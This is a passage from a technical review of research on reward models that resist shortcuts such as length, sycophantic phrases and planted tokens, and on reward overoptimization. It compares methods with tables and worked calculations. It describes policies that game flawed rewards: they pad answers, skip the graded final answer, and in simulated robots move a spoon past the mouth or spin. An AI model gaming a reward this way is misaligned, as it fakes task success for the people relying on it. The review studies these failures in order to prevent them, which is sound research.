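A reward model has no judge to exploit during training, but its sources of comparisons differ in reliability much as the prompts in these experiments do. In the length example, V-REx needs a β of about 18.6 to reject the length-only model. At that weight, it starts to raise the better source's loss once the gap between the two sources' losses exceeds 1/18.6, or 0.054. Suppose labellers prefer the better response 80% of the time in one source and 75% of the time in another. Even a reward model that judges quality perfectly, with the best margin for each source, has losses of 0.500 and 0.562, and the gap of 0.062 is over the threshold. So even with this small difference in reliability, a penalty strong enough to remove the shortcut would also begin to worsen the fit to the more careful labellers.

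An anchored penalty would protect the careful source but keep adding weight to the careless one. Pulling the open-ended forms of a request towards the anchor makes sense for a policy, which can in principle behave equally well on every form. But a reward model can't bring its loss on careless labels down to its loss on careful ones without memorizing the mistakes, so the gap that drives the penalty never closes. With an anchored penalty as strong as the V-REx penalty above, a gap of 0.062 would more than double the careless source's weight. A developer adapting AIR would first have to estimate how much of each source's loss is noise, and anchor only the remainder.

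## Do reward models trained to ignore named shortcuts do better?

Reward models trained to ignore named shortcuts usually do better when researchers plant a shortcut in the training data and then test on data where it no longer holds. On ordinary test sets the gains are a few points at most and are harder to attribute to removing a shortcut. All the methods in these experiments apply some invariance penalty to the reward model itself, though none is IRM, V-REx or group DRO. Causal reward modelling (CRM) and PRISM penalize cues that the developer names in advance. CausalRM is meant to separate out irrelevant cues without the developer naming them, and DIAL, the domain-adversarial method, relies on unlabelled data from deployment.

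The comparisons vary in quality. CRM, CausalRM and DIAL are each compared with a standard reward model trained on the same preference data, while most of PRISM's baselines were trained on other data. CausalRM and DIAL report results from three runs, CRM does so for one of its four experiments, and PRISM reports no error bars.

### Two penalties on a named cue

CRM aims at counterfactual invariance. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, point out that training for it directly would need counterfactual examples, such as a 50-word version of a 100-word answer, which are hard to obtain. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who tested V-REx on policies.) They settle for a weaker condition that follows from it: the scores should be statistically independent of the cue. They sort responses into bins by length, for example, and minimize

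Bradley–Terry loss + λ · Σ over pairs of bins of MMD(scores in one bin, scores in the other).

This "unconditional" version can penalize a reward model that judges only quality. In the length example, the longer response is preferred in 85% of the pooled pairs, and the preferred response is the better one 75% of the time. The longer response is therefore better in 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 67.5% of pairs. Such a model gives longer responses higher scores on average, and the penalty applies to this difference. To equalize the averages while keeping a weight of 1.10 on quality, the model would need a weight of about −0.39 on length, so it would score a longer answer below an equally good shorter one.

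A "conditional" version compares the bins separately for preferred and rejected responses. The quality-only model then has no penalty, because quality in the example doesn't depend on length once the label is fixed. Wang and colleagues derive the unconditional version from a causal diagram in which the cue biases the label directly, and they test both versions.

PRISM can handle several cues at once. Ye and colleagues compute length and variety of vocabulary with simple rules, and have GPT-4o rate responses from 0 to 10 on traits such as sycophancy and creativity. The loss is

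−log σ(m − λ₁·K) + λ₂ · Σ over features of (correlation between scores and feature)².

K measures how similar the two responses are on the extracted features. It is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. Since K doesn't depend on the scores, it only changes how much each pair counts in training. The slope of the loss goes from σ(−m) to σ(λ₁K − m), which is at most e^λ₁ times as steep. Ye and colleagues never raise λ₁ above 0.1, so a pair with matching features counts at most 10.5% more. Giving such pairs more weight is sensible, because length can't explain a preference between two equally long responses, but the effect is small. Training also adjusts how much each feature contributes to K, and because the loss falls as K falls, it will tend to favour the features on which the responses differ most, which shrinks the effect further.

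The method therefore relies mostly on the correlation penalty, which has two weaknesses. One is that the extracted features include "helpfulness", GPT-4o's rating of how helpful and informative each response is. Applied as written, the penalty discourages the reward model from giving scores that correlate with these ratings, even though helpfulness is a large part of what a reward model is supposed to predict.

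The other is that the correlation pools responses to different prompts. Suppose two answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and score 1 and 2, while two answers to another prompt have 300 and 400 words and score 0.5 and 1.5. Length and score are uncorrelated across the four answers, but the longer answer to each prompt scores one point higher. The part of the score that depends only on the prompt hides the bias, even though it doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt. CRM's penalty on scores can miss a bias in the same way.

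### Policies trained with CRM

Wang and colleagues tested CRM by using PPO to train Llama-3 8B policies on its scores. They don't report how often the reward models ranked pairs correctly.

Their sycophancy experiment used 1,727 examples in which the user suggests an answer. They put the phrase "Yes, you are right." before the preferred response 80% of the time and before the rejected one 20% of the time. After PPO, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with a standard reward model, 62.6% with unconditional CRM and 19.8% with conditional CRM.

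The measure requires all 50 responses to contain the phrase, so a small drop in how often the phrase appears can look like a large improvement. If every response had the same independent chance of containing it, these figures would correspond to 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8% of responses. The chance presumably varies between prompts, so the real reduction could be much larger. The user's suggestion was also always correct in this dataset, so the experiment shows that CRM can discourage a phrase, but not that it makes a policy more willing to correct people.

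The length experiment is the most convincing of the four because its baseline already included a direct remedy for the shortcut. Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies with conditional CRM, varying the number of bins, the penalty weight and the strength of PPO's KL penalty. They compared these with 56 policies trained with a standard reward model, varying the KL penalty, the learning rate and an explicit penalty on length. The CRM policies had higher win rates against the starting model on a smoothed average, and the best of them also did better than the best baseline policies. With heavier CRM penalties, the reward model ranked shorter responses higher, but the experiment doesn't show whether those rankings were correct.

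For concept bias, the prompt was a review to classify and the preferred response was the correct label, "positive" or "negative". Wang and colleagues filtered the training reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table gives the policies' accuracy on reviews that mention the concept and the size of their bias towards one label when the concept appears (zero is best). Each figure is an average over three concepts.

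| Reward model | Yelp, accuracy | Yelp, bias | IMDB, accuracy | IMDB, bias | Amazon, accuracy | Amazon, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.1% | 13.9 | 73.9% | 18.2 | 67.0% | 9.9 |
| Conditional CRM | 98.6% | 0.6 | 57.6% | 6.2 | 82.4% | 1.8 |
| Unconditional CRM | 97.7% | 3.8 | 88.0% | 11.7 | 65.3% | 2.3 |

Both versions reduced the bias on all three datasets, but less bias didn't always mean higher accuracy. Conditional CRM lost 16 points of accuracy on IMDB's film reviews, and unconditional CRM removed three-quarters of the bias on Amazon's shoe reviews without any gain in accuracy. Low bias alone doesn't show that a policy is accurate, since random guessing is unbiased too. The Yelp result may overstate CRM's benefit. CRM's 98% accuracy there shows that the model can do the task almost perfectly, and a bias of 14 points doesn't obviously explain why the standard policy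 got 30% of the reviews wrong, so something else may have gone wrong in the standard policy's PPO run.

The last experiment used 35,567 comparisons that mention demographic terms, with 60 bins for combinations of age, gender and race. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly these attributes affected the policy's decisions, such as whether to prioritize a patient for a kidney transplant. The average effect was 0.121 with the standard reward model, 0.084 with conditional CRM and 0.058 with unconditional CRM. Most of the improvement came from a smaller effect of age. When a name was the only clue to race and gender in the prompt, unconditional CRM lowered the effect of age from 0.261 to 0.036 but lowered the effect of race only from 0.230 to 0.213. Conditional CRM raised the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264. The general quality of the responses, as rated by GPT-4o, changed little.

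Each of these experiments tested the reward model on the same shortcut it had been penalized for using. They are evidence that the penalty can reduce reliance on a known shortcut, but they don't show how the model performs when it encounters one that nobody listed.

### PRISM on RewardBench and RM-Bench

Ye and colleagues trained PRISM on about 800,000 comparisons collected by the RLHFlow project. RLHFlow's own standard reward model is therefore the nearest thing to a matched baseline. These are the RewardBench scores of three reward models based on Llama-3 8B:

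| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (RLHFlow) | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| GRM | 98.6 | 67.8 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 87.0 |
| PRISM | 98.7 | 68.3 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 87.8 |

(The paper also lists a standard Llama-3 8B model with the same four section scores but an average of 83.6. The four scores average 84.7.)

PRISM scores 3.1 points higher than the standard model but only 0.8 higher than GRM, which adds an ordinary text-generation loss to reward-model training and uses no list of shortcuts. On Chat-Hard, the section with most of the deliberately misleading responses, PRISM leads GRM by half a point. Ye and colleagues give no error bars because they say their method is deterministic. But in Mandal and colleagues' experiments, two standard reward models that should have differed only by chance were 0.6 points apart on the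 same benchmark.

RM-Bench is more informative, because style favours the wrong response in its hard comparisons.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 31.0 |
| PRISM (Llama-3.1-8B) | 90.6 | 76.3 | 46.9 | 43.7 |

PRISM beats Skywork by 1.6 points on easy and normal comparisons but by only 0.3 on hard ones, where style is misleading, so little of its overall gain comes from the hard cases. It still scores below chance on them, six points behind URM. The two baselines were trained on different data, so it is difficult to attribute any of these differences to the training objective.

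PRISM's results also contain a mistake somewhere. Its reported average is 71.0, but the three levels average 71.3 and the four subject domains average 73.1. For every other model in the paper's table, the level and domain averages agree to within about a tenth of a point. PRISM leads Skywork by only 0.9 points in the reported average, so the mistake could affect the comparison.

On the same benchmark, Ye and colleagues found almost no correlation between PRISM's scores and length, tone or sycophancy, whereas a standard model's scores correlated strongly with length. This is compatible with the 44-point gap between easy and hard comparisons, because the correlation pools different prompts and can miss a preference for longer answers to the same prompt. The gap could also come partly from Markdown formatting, which RM-Bench varies but which isn't one of PRISM's features.

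Ye and colleagues used PRISM to produce two policies, one by selecting the best of eight responses from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and the other by labeling comparisons for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses with GPT-4's, both had higher win rates than policies based on a standard reward model or on two earlier methods for reducing shortcuts, and their responses were of moderate length. These results are better evidence for PRISM than the correlations are, but they also lack error bars, and no experiment separates the effect of the correlation penalty from that of K.

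### A method that isn't told the shortcut

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the reward model's embedding of each response into two vectors. The "causal" vector has 128 numbers and the "non-causal" one has 512. Their method, CausalRM, trains them with several objectives at once:

- The reward head sees only the causal vector and minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss.
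- A KL penalty on each vector limits how much information it can carry.
- A decoder has to reconstruct the original embedding from the two vectors together.
- An adversarial head tries to predict the preference from the non-causal vector, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail.

These additions cost little, with 6.5 hours of training compared with 6.2 for a standard reward model.

The study also compares CausalRM with methods that need a named shortcut, including ODIN, which gives the reward model separate outputs for quality and length, and the MMD penalty from CRM. InfoRM, like CausalRM, needs no named shortcut, but it compresses the embedding into a single vector. In mathematics, the reward models had to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the named shortcut was length. In dialogue, Yang and colleagues planted a shortcut by putting "Sure, here is the response:"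 in front of 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in Anthropic's preference data. In testing, they added it to 30% of each. "New" refers to datasets the models weren't trained on.

| Reward model | Shortcut named? | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Planted phrase, familiar | Planted phrase, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | Yes | 68.8% | 83.2% | 66.7% | 57.5% |
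| MMD penalty | Yes | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| InfoRM | No | 66.1% | 82.5% | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| CausalRM | No | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

The planted phrase is a severe test because when only one response in a training pair has it, that response is preferred 94% of the time. Without the planted phrase, the standard model scored 70.6% on familiar dialogue data. If it kept that accuracy on other pairs but always chose the response with the phrase when only one had it, it would score about 62% on the modified test. Its actual score of 59.2% suggests that it relied on the phrase almost completely.

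The MMD penalty recovered 7.9 of the 11.4 points that the standard model lost on familiar data, and 4.0 of the 5.8 it lost on new data. In mathematics, where nobody had planted a shortcut, the same penalty added only 1.4 points on familiar data and 0.6 on new data. Image and text classifiers showed the same pattern. These figures fill a gap in the evidence for CRM, but they come from a team that has a competing method and so had less reason to tune the penalty carefully.

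CausalRM had the highest average in all four columns. On the original dialogue data, without the planted phrase, it scored 72.3% on familiar comparisons and 62.3% on new ones, compared with 70.6% and 59.7% for the standard model. These gains are well above the variation between runs, which was at most half a point for the averages. However, about three-quarters of the gain on new dialogue data comes from TruthfulQA, and CausalRM scored lower than the standard model on three of the thirteen individual test sets, including MATH (58.4% against 60.2%).

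It is less clear why CausalRM ignores the planted phrase. The adversarial head can use any phrase that predicts preference, so training pushes the network to remove that phrase from the non-causal vector. The decoder still needs the information, so it should end up in the causal vector, which the reward depends on. Limiting the causal vector's capacity might remove a weak cue, but this one was very strong.

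Yang and colleagues prove that the method's causal factor can be recovered, up to a reversible transformation. The proof requires several environments in which the irrelevant factors vary enough, and a learned representation that has the same distribution in every environment. CausalRM's training data has no environment labels and its loss doesn't compare environments, so nothing enforces the second condition. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain the experimental results.

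The components also have to be balanced. Without the adversarial head, accuracy in mathematics fell to 67.0% on familiar data and 81.5% on new data, slightly worse than the standard model. Without the two KL penalties, it fell to 60.4% and 74.6%. Yang and colleagues tested different penalty weights on the same seven mathematics test sets and got the best results near the values they chose. If they used those tests to choose the weights, the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

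The tests of what CausalRM's scores respond to are more thorough than most. Among correct maths solutions, its average score hardly changed with length, with a standard deviation across length bins of 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. A reward model that gave every solution the same score would also pass that test, so a second test changed only the final answer, from right to wrong in 700 correct solutions and from wrong to right in 700 incorrect ones. CausalRM's score fell for 86.1% of the solutions made wrong and rose for 86.6% of those corrected, compared with 65.0% and 63.7% for the standard model. Correcting the final answer usually makes it disagree with the working above it, so a preference for consistent solutions can't explain why the corrected solutions scored higher.

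### Similar accuracy, very different policies

Yang and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and measured how many maths problems they solved. On the new datasets, the accuracy of the reward model was a poor guide to how well the policy would do:

| Reward model | Reward model's accuracy | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 80.0% |
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
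| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

(GoalRM adds a contrastive loss that helps the embeddings distinguish preferred from rejected responses.)

The standard model, GoalRM and InfoRM score within a point of each other on the pairs used to test reward models, but the policies trained on them are up to 39 points apart. The policy trained on InfoRM's scores learned to stop before writing the boxed final answer that the grader looks for. The test pairs contained solutions by a different language model, so they may have had few examples of this fault. A benchmark of fixed pairs can easily miss the mistake that a policy learns to exploit.

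CausalRM's policy scored 6.5 points higher than the standard reward model's but only 1.1 points higher than GoalRM's. Much of the improvement over standard training may therefore come from generally better embeddings, which GoalRM also provides without an adversarial head or a separate non-causal vector.

In dialogue, Qwen3-Max, a large language model, judged the policies on new prompts. It preferred the CausalRM policy in 51.3% of cases and the standard policy in 16.1%, with ties in the rest. Against GoalRM's policy, the CausalRM policy won 31.6% of cases and lost 17.8%. Two other language models, used as judges, gave the same overall ranking.

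All of these comparisons used models with about 7 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also trained versions of CausalRM with 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, but had no standard reward models of the same sizes to compare them with, so it isn't known whether the advantage persists in larger models.

### Adapting to unlabelled data

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on four kinds of transfer with Gemma-2B and averaged the results over three runs. The last column gives results for a reward model trained on labelled target data, which a developer in this situation wouldn't have.

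| Transfer | Measure | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | Accuracy | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal rewrites to original Reddit posts | Accuracy | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled examples to the full dataset | Accuracy | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Short parts of essays to whole essays | Rank correlation | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

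DIAL did as well as training on target labels when transferring across languages, a setting that fits the assumption behind its error bound. In the third row, the ten examples come from the same distribution as the test data, so the result shows that unlabelled data can make up for a lack of labels, but not that DIAL helps with deployment shift.

On essays, DIAL closed only about 14% of the gap to a model with target labels. Two simpler baselines had slightly better rank correlations. Adding a text-generation loss on the preferred source responses gave 0.562, and adding next-word prediction on the unlabelled essays gave 0.558. The differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the three methods are effectively tied. By ordinary correlation, DIAL was slightly ahead, at 0.577 compared with 0.567 for both baselines. Judging a whole essay requires criteria that aren't needed to judge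 a thesis statement or a piece of evidence, and matching embeddings can't supply them.

Wu and Choudhury also built a test with a deliberate shortcut. The reward model had to pick the odd one out of five foods, and in training the other four always came from the same category, such as desserts. The model could therefore learn to choose whatever isn't a dessert, which fails when the other four are fruits. Average accuracy on new categories was 31.8% with source labels only and 55.9% with DIAL, compared with 20% for guessing. DIAL was better in all 20 combinations of training and test categories.

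That success depends on the target data looking different from the source data, and on the model matching the right things across the two. Wu and Choudhury warn that it might match the wrong ones. If the source task is to pick a vegetable from among fruits and the target task is to pick a fruit from among vegetables, the model can match fruits with vegetables and keep the rule "not a fruit". It would then do well on the source and match the two domains closely, but give wrong answers on the target. Wu and Choudhury recommend more varied target data to guard against this.

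Their last experiment addresses the shift that a policy causes as it trains. After each epoch of PPO, they sampled new responses from the policy and used DIAL to match them to the original labelled data, so the reward model kept adapting without new labels. The policy had to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous and refuse harmful ones. It improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on the evaluation set. The experiment used 227 training prompts and three runs.

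This is a promising use of unlabelled data, because the policy's new responses are easy to collect. But the responses that exploit the reward model aren't labelled as exploits. If a policy has started to pad its answers, matching may teach the reward model to disregard length, or the reward model may treat padded answers like the good long answers in the original data and keep rewarding them.

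## Can preference data supply environments that cover deployment?

IRM and V-REx can remove a shortcut that nobody has named, but only if the developer can divide the preference data into environments that expose it. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, set out two conditions for such a division:

- The real standard stays fixed. Once you know the features that people judge by, knowing which environment a pair came from doesn't help you predict the label.
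- Every shortcut varies. For each shortcut, some available division of the data changes its relationship to the label.

The length example meets both conditions. Knowing the environment lowers the best possible loss of a length-only model from 0.423 to 0.413, but leaves that of a quality-only model at 0.562. Lin and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting where the model selects features from a list, their method needs both conditions to find the right features, and that they are sufficient under some further assumptions. The method discards a feature that people care about if the real standard changes, and it keeps a shortcut that never varies.

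### Six ways to divide preference data

Applying these conditions to preference data is mostly a matter of reasoning, since few studies have measured how shortcuts vary within it.

| Environments | Does the shortcut vary? | Does the real standard stay fixed? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt domains | Often | Only within one kind of task | Almost none |
| Languages | Little in translations, more in native data | Mostly | Low for translations, high for new comparisons |
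| Rater pools | Probably | Often not | Low, if the developer recorded who rated what |
| Dataset sources | Probably | Hard to know | None |
| Policy checkpoints | Yes, once a policy exploits the shortcut | Yes, with the same raters | New comparisons every round |
| Checkable and open-ended versions of a task | Probably | Yes, but label noise differs | Low, where a program can check answers |

Prompt domains are the obvious environments to start with for a cue such as length, but the standard for judging responses can change with the topic. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) uses Anthropic's preference data as an example of a distribution shift. Small models learn from helpfulness comparisons and then label harmlessness comparisons for a larger model. Detailed instructions may make a response more helpful but also more harmful. An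 invariance penalty across the two sets would treat detail as a shortcut in both.

Translating the comparisons keeps the standard nearly fixed, but it also preserves which response is longer, so it won't expose a preference for length. Comparisons collected from native speakers would vary more, partly because the raters would be different people.

Dividing preference data by rater pool is riskier than it looks, because a rater's taste or carelessness directly affects the label, and Lin and colleagues rule out dividing data by anything that directly causes the label. Label noise will also differ most between pools when the prompts are new, if human raters behave like the models Jeon and colleagues studied. They trained 20 copies of a small model from different random starting points and found that accuracy varied much more between copies on new kinds of data than on familiar ones.

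Dividing preference data by prompt can also partly divide it by rater. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns of confounding by users' own objectives, a problem it says it is the first to identify. For example, someone who wants working code and someone who is learning to program will write different prompts and judge the answers differently.

Using dataset sources as environments requires no extra labelling, but sources usually differ in prompts, raters, instructions and the models that wrote the responses, all at once. If a cue predicts preference better in one source than in another, the developer can't easily tell which difference is responsible. As the earlier V-REx calculation showed, even a modest difference in how carefully raters label can make the penalty harmful.

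Pairing checkable and open-ended versions of the same task keeps the standard fixed by design. When a program checks only the final answer to a maths problem, the result doesn't depend on style, so style should predict the label less well than it does with human judges. The program's labels are also more reliable, which is why Wang and colleagues used the checkable versions as anchors. The approach covers only tasks that have a checkable version.

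### Can an algorithm find the environments?

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method, EIIL, that needs no environment labels. It has two stages:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way and freeze it. Then divide the training examples into two environments so as to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
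2. Train a new model on those environments with IRM or group DRO.

Suppose the reference model in the length example uses only length and gives the longer response a margin of 1.73. The quantity inside the IRMv1 penalty, m·σ(−m), is +0.26 when the longer response won and −1.47 when the shorter one won. The longer response won in 85% of the pooled pairs, so the terms cancel on average. Putting the two kinds of pair in separate environments prevents this, so EIIL recovers the groups "longer preferred" and "shorter preferred" without anyone naming length. The averages in these groups are much further apart than in the original environments, where they were +0.087 and −0.087.

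Creager and colleagues found large gains on benchmarks where the reference model had learned the shortcut. On Colored MNIST, EIIL scored 68.4% on the test environment, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the true environments and 13.8% for ERM. With group DRO as the second stage, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7% on Waterbirds and from 61.6% to 67.0% on CivilComments. Group DRO with the true group labels scored 84.6% on Waterbirds and 69.8% on CivilComments. EIIL still needed some group labels on CivilComments, because Creager and colleagues tuned every method on that dataset by worst-group validation accuracy.

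But if the reference model has learned quality instead of length, the same procedure leads IRM to rely on the wrong feature. The procedure separates the pairs in which labellers chose the better response from those in which they chose the worse one. Quality then predicts every label in one environment and none in the other, while length predicts 85% of labels in both. IRM therefore treats quality as the shortcut and keeps length, and accuracy in deployment is 10%.

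Lin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can escape this problem using only the pooled inputs and labels. Their example has the same numbers as the length example. One cue agrees with the label in 75% of cases and the other in 85%, with independent errors. At least two histories could have produced these data:

- People judge quality, which predicts 75% of labels everywhere. Length predicts 80% in one environment and 90% in the other.
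- People really do want longer answers, and length predicts 85% of labels everywhere. Quality predicts 70% in one environment and 80% in the other.

Both histories give identical pooled data, but the shortcut is length in one and quality in the other. The theorem shows more generally that whenever the shortcuts in pooled data carry some information about the label, a different history with different stable features fits the data equally well.

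To test this, Lin and colleagues built a second version of Colored MNIST in which colour is the stable cue and the digit's shape is the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on test data where the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses.

| Training method | Environment labels? | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

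EIIL removed colour both times because the reference model had learned colour. It therefore depends on ERM learning the wrong cue. Creager and colleagues found the same dependence when they varied the label noise in the original dataset. EIIL matched or beat IRM when more than 20% of labels were wrong, but failed when fewer than 10% were, because ERM then learned the digit's shape.

A large reward model will probably use both quality and shortcuts, so its errors will include pairs where a shortcut misled it, pairs with careless labels and pairs on which people disagree. Automatic grouping can't separate these three kinds of pairs by itself, and neither can the classifier that Zheng and colleagues used to infer groups from returns. It is safer to have the algorithm propose groups and a person read them. If a group contains mostly pairs where the shorter response won, length may be a shortcut,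 and the developer can decide whether it is.

Side information can replace part of that judgement. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, learns to assign examples to environments from an extra variable, such as the date or place of collection. They tested it on CelebA photographs in which gender was a shortcut for smiling. ERM's worst accuracy across the test environments was 47.6%. ZIN's was also 47.6% with one extra attribute, such as whether the person looked young, but rose to 67.3% with seven. IRM scored 75.0% with environments based on gender itself.

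How much ZIN improves on ERM depends on the variable it uses. In classifying land cover in a new region, ERM scored 58.3%, while ZIN scored 66.1% using location and 62.5% using climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score with climate to the fact that climate itself helps predict land cover, which breaks the condition that the real standard stays fixed. For preference data, the collection date or the model that wrote the responses would be a better candidate than the rater's identity.

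Raters can also supply side information directly. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds stated reasons to the preferences used to train agents. A reason such as "this one answers the question" gives some information about why the rater made a choice, which the choice alone doesn't provide.

### When the variation is legitimate

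A cue's relation to quality can vary between environments without the cue being a shortcut. Suppose the longer response is better 80% of the time when the user asks for an explanation, but only 30% of the time when the user asks for a fact. If each kind of prompt is an environment, the best reward margins for the longer response are the log-odds, 1.39 and −0.85, so IRM rejects length as unstable. A reward model that ignores length loses information that would help it compare responses to both kinds of prompt.

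The usual reply is correct that the reward model should condition on the prompt. It can then learn that length is good in explanations and bad in factual answers, a rule that is the same in every environment. But if the environments are prompt domains, they again barely overlap, and IRM can accept a separate shortcut for each domain. To expose shortcuts, the environments have to differ in their responses to the same kind of prompt, which would require two policies answering the same questions rather than two sets of questions.

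Another reply is to penalize only the part of the score that quality doesn't explain. If the developer has a separate measure q of how much better one response is, such as an expert's rating, the penalty can apply to the correlation between

m − E[m | q]

and the difference in length. A longer answer that earns its score through better content then costs nothing. This needs a trustworthy q for at least some of the data. Using the preference label in place of q, as the conditional penalty in causal reward modelling does, is cheaper but cruder. Among preferred responses, the longer ones may still be better on average, and the penalty would count that as bias.

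Disagreement between raters is harder to handle. Suppose two equally large groups see the same responses, and one prefers the detailed answer 80% of the time while the other prefers the concise one 80% of the time. ERM gives both answers the same score, with a loss of 0.693. V-REx gives the same result, since the two groups' losses are already equal. The equal scores make raters look indifferent to detail, although both groups have a strong preference about it.

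Naming the group in the prompt, as Ramesh and colleagues did, avoids this and lowers the loss in the example to 0.500 for both groups. But the developer must then decide which group's standard applies to each user. Conditioning on the group also preserves its biases along with its tastes, such as a preference for long answers that arose because its raters were in a hurry.

Weighting raters by apparent reliability is useful when they differ in skill, but if they differ in taste, it could favour one group's views and treat another's as errors. Jeon and colleagues' method learns a weight for each small labelling model while training the larger one, and it usually gave the most weight to the most accurate labeller.

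### Optimizing the score until quality falls

Even well-chosen environments contain only responses that existed before the policy began to optimize the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens once that optimization begins. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

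They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d).

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly further optimization reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and by d = α/β the gain has fallen to zero. Halving β would double both the distance to the peak and the gain there. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

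Larger proxies had smaller values of β under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Four passes over the same data were no better than one, whereas four times as much data gave much better results. A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It ended optimization sooner but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

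Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mostly to responses unlike the training data. If the proxy score were just the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for high proxy scores would be less effective but would never lower the gold score. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. If an invariance-based objective makes a reward model more robust, it should lower β. Measuring β would therefore test these objectives more directly than measuring accuracy on fixed pairs.

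Correcting for one shortcut may not be enough to reduce overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on length. A length correction changed how win rates varied with KL divergence, but it didn't reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

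How much data would it take to optimize further safely? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K:

gain ≤ σ·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 10,000 to a million comparisons adds about 4.6 to the budget and, with p = 1, raises the largest possible gain by only about a fifth. Aouad and colleagues tested the form of this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law's form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

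In this setting, the limit holds whatever objective the developer uses to train the reward model. But the derivation treats the rewards of different responses as independent and leaves out shared features such as length. Invariance-based objectives act on these features, so the derivation doesn't rule out that the objectives help.

### Accurate reward models, failed robots

Gao and colleagues show that quality falls, but they don't identify which cues cause the fall. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) could inspect the cues because they used simulated robots whose true reward they knew. They added random actions to an expert policy to produce good and bad attempts, and used the true reward to label 52,326 comparisons per task. They then trained a small neural network on the comparisons and a policy on the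 network's scores.

| Task | Learned reward's test accuracy | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward also scored the policy trained on it above the successful policy on all three tasks, so the fault lay in the reward, not the policy's training. In the feeding task, nearly all the attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. The two distances are the same in front of the face, but the signed distance is negative behind the head, so the robot earned a higher score by moving the spoon past the mouth.

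In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with success in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Leaving out irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds removed this shortcut and greatly improved the policy. It didn't help with feeding, because the distance between spoon and mouth is a relevant input. The network had learned the wrong rule for distances that weren't in the training data.

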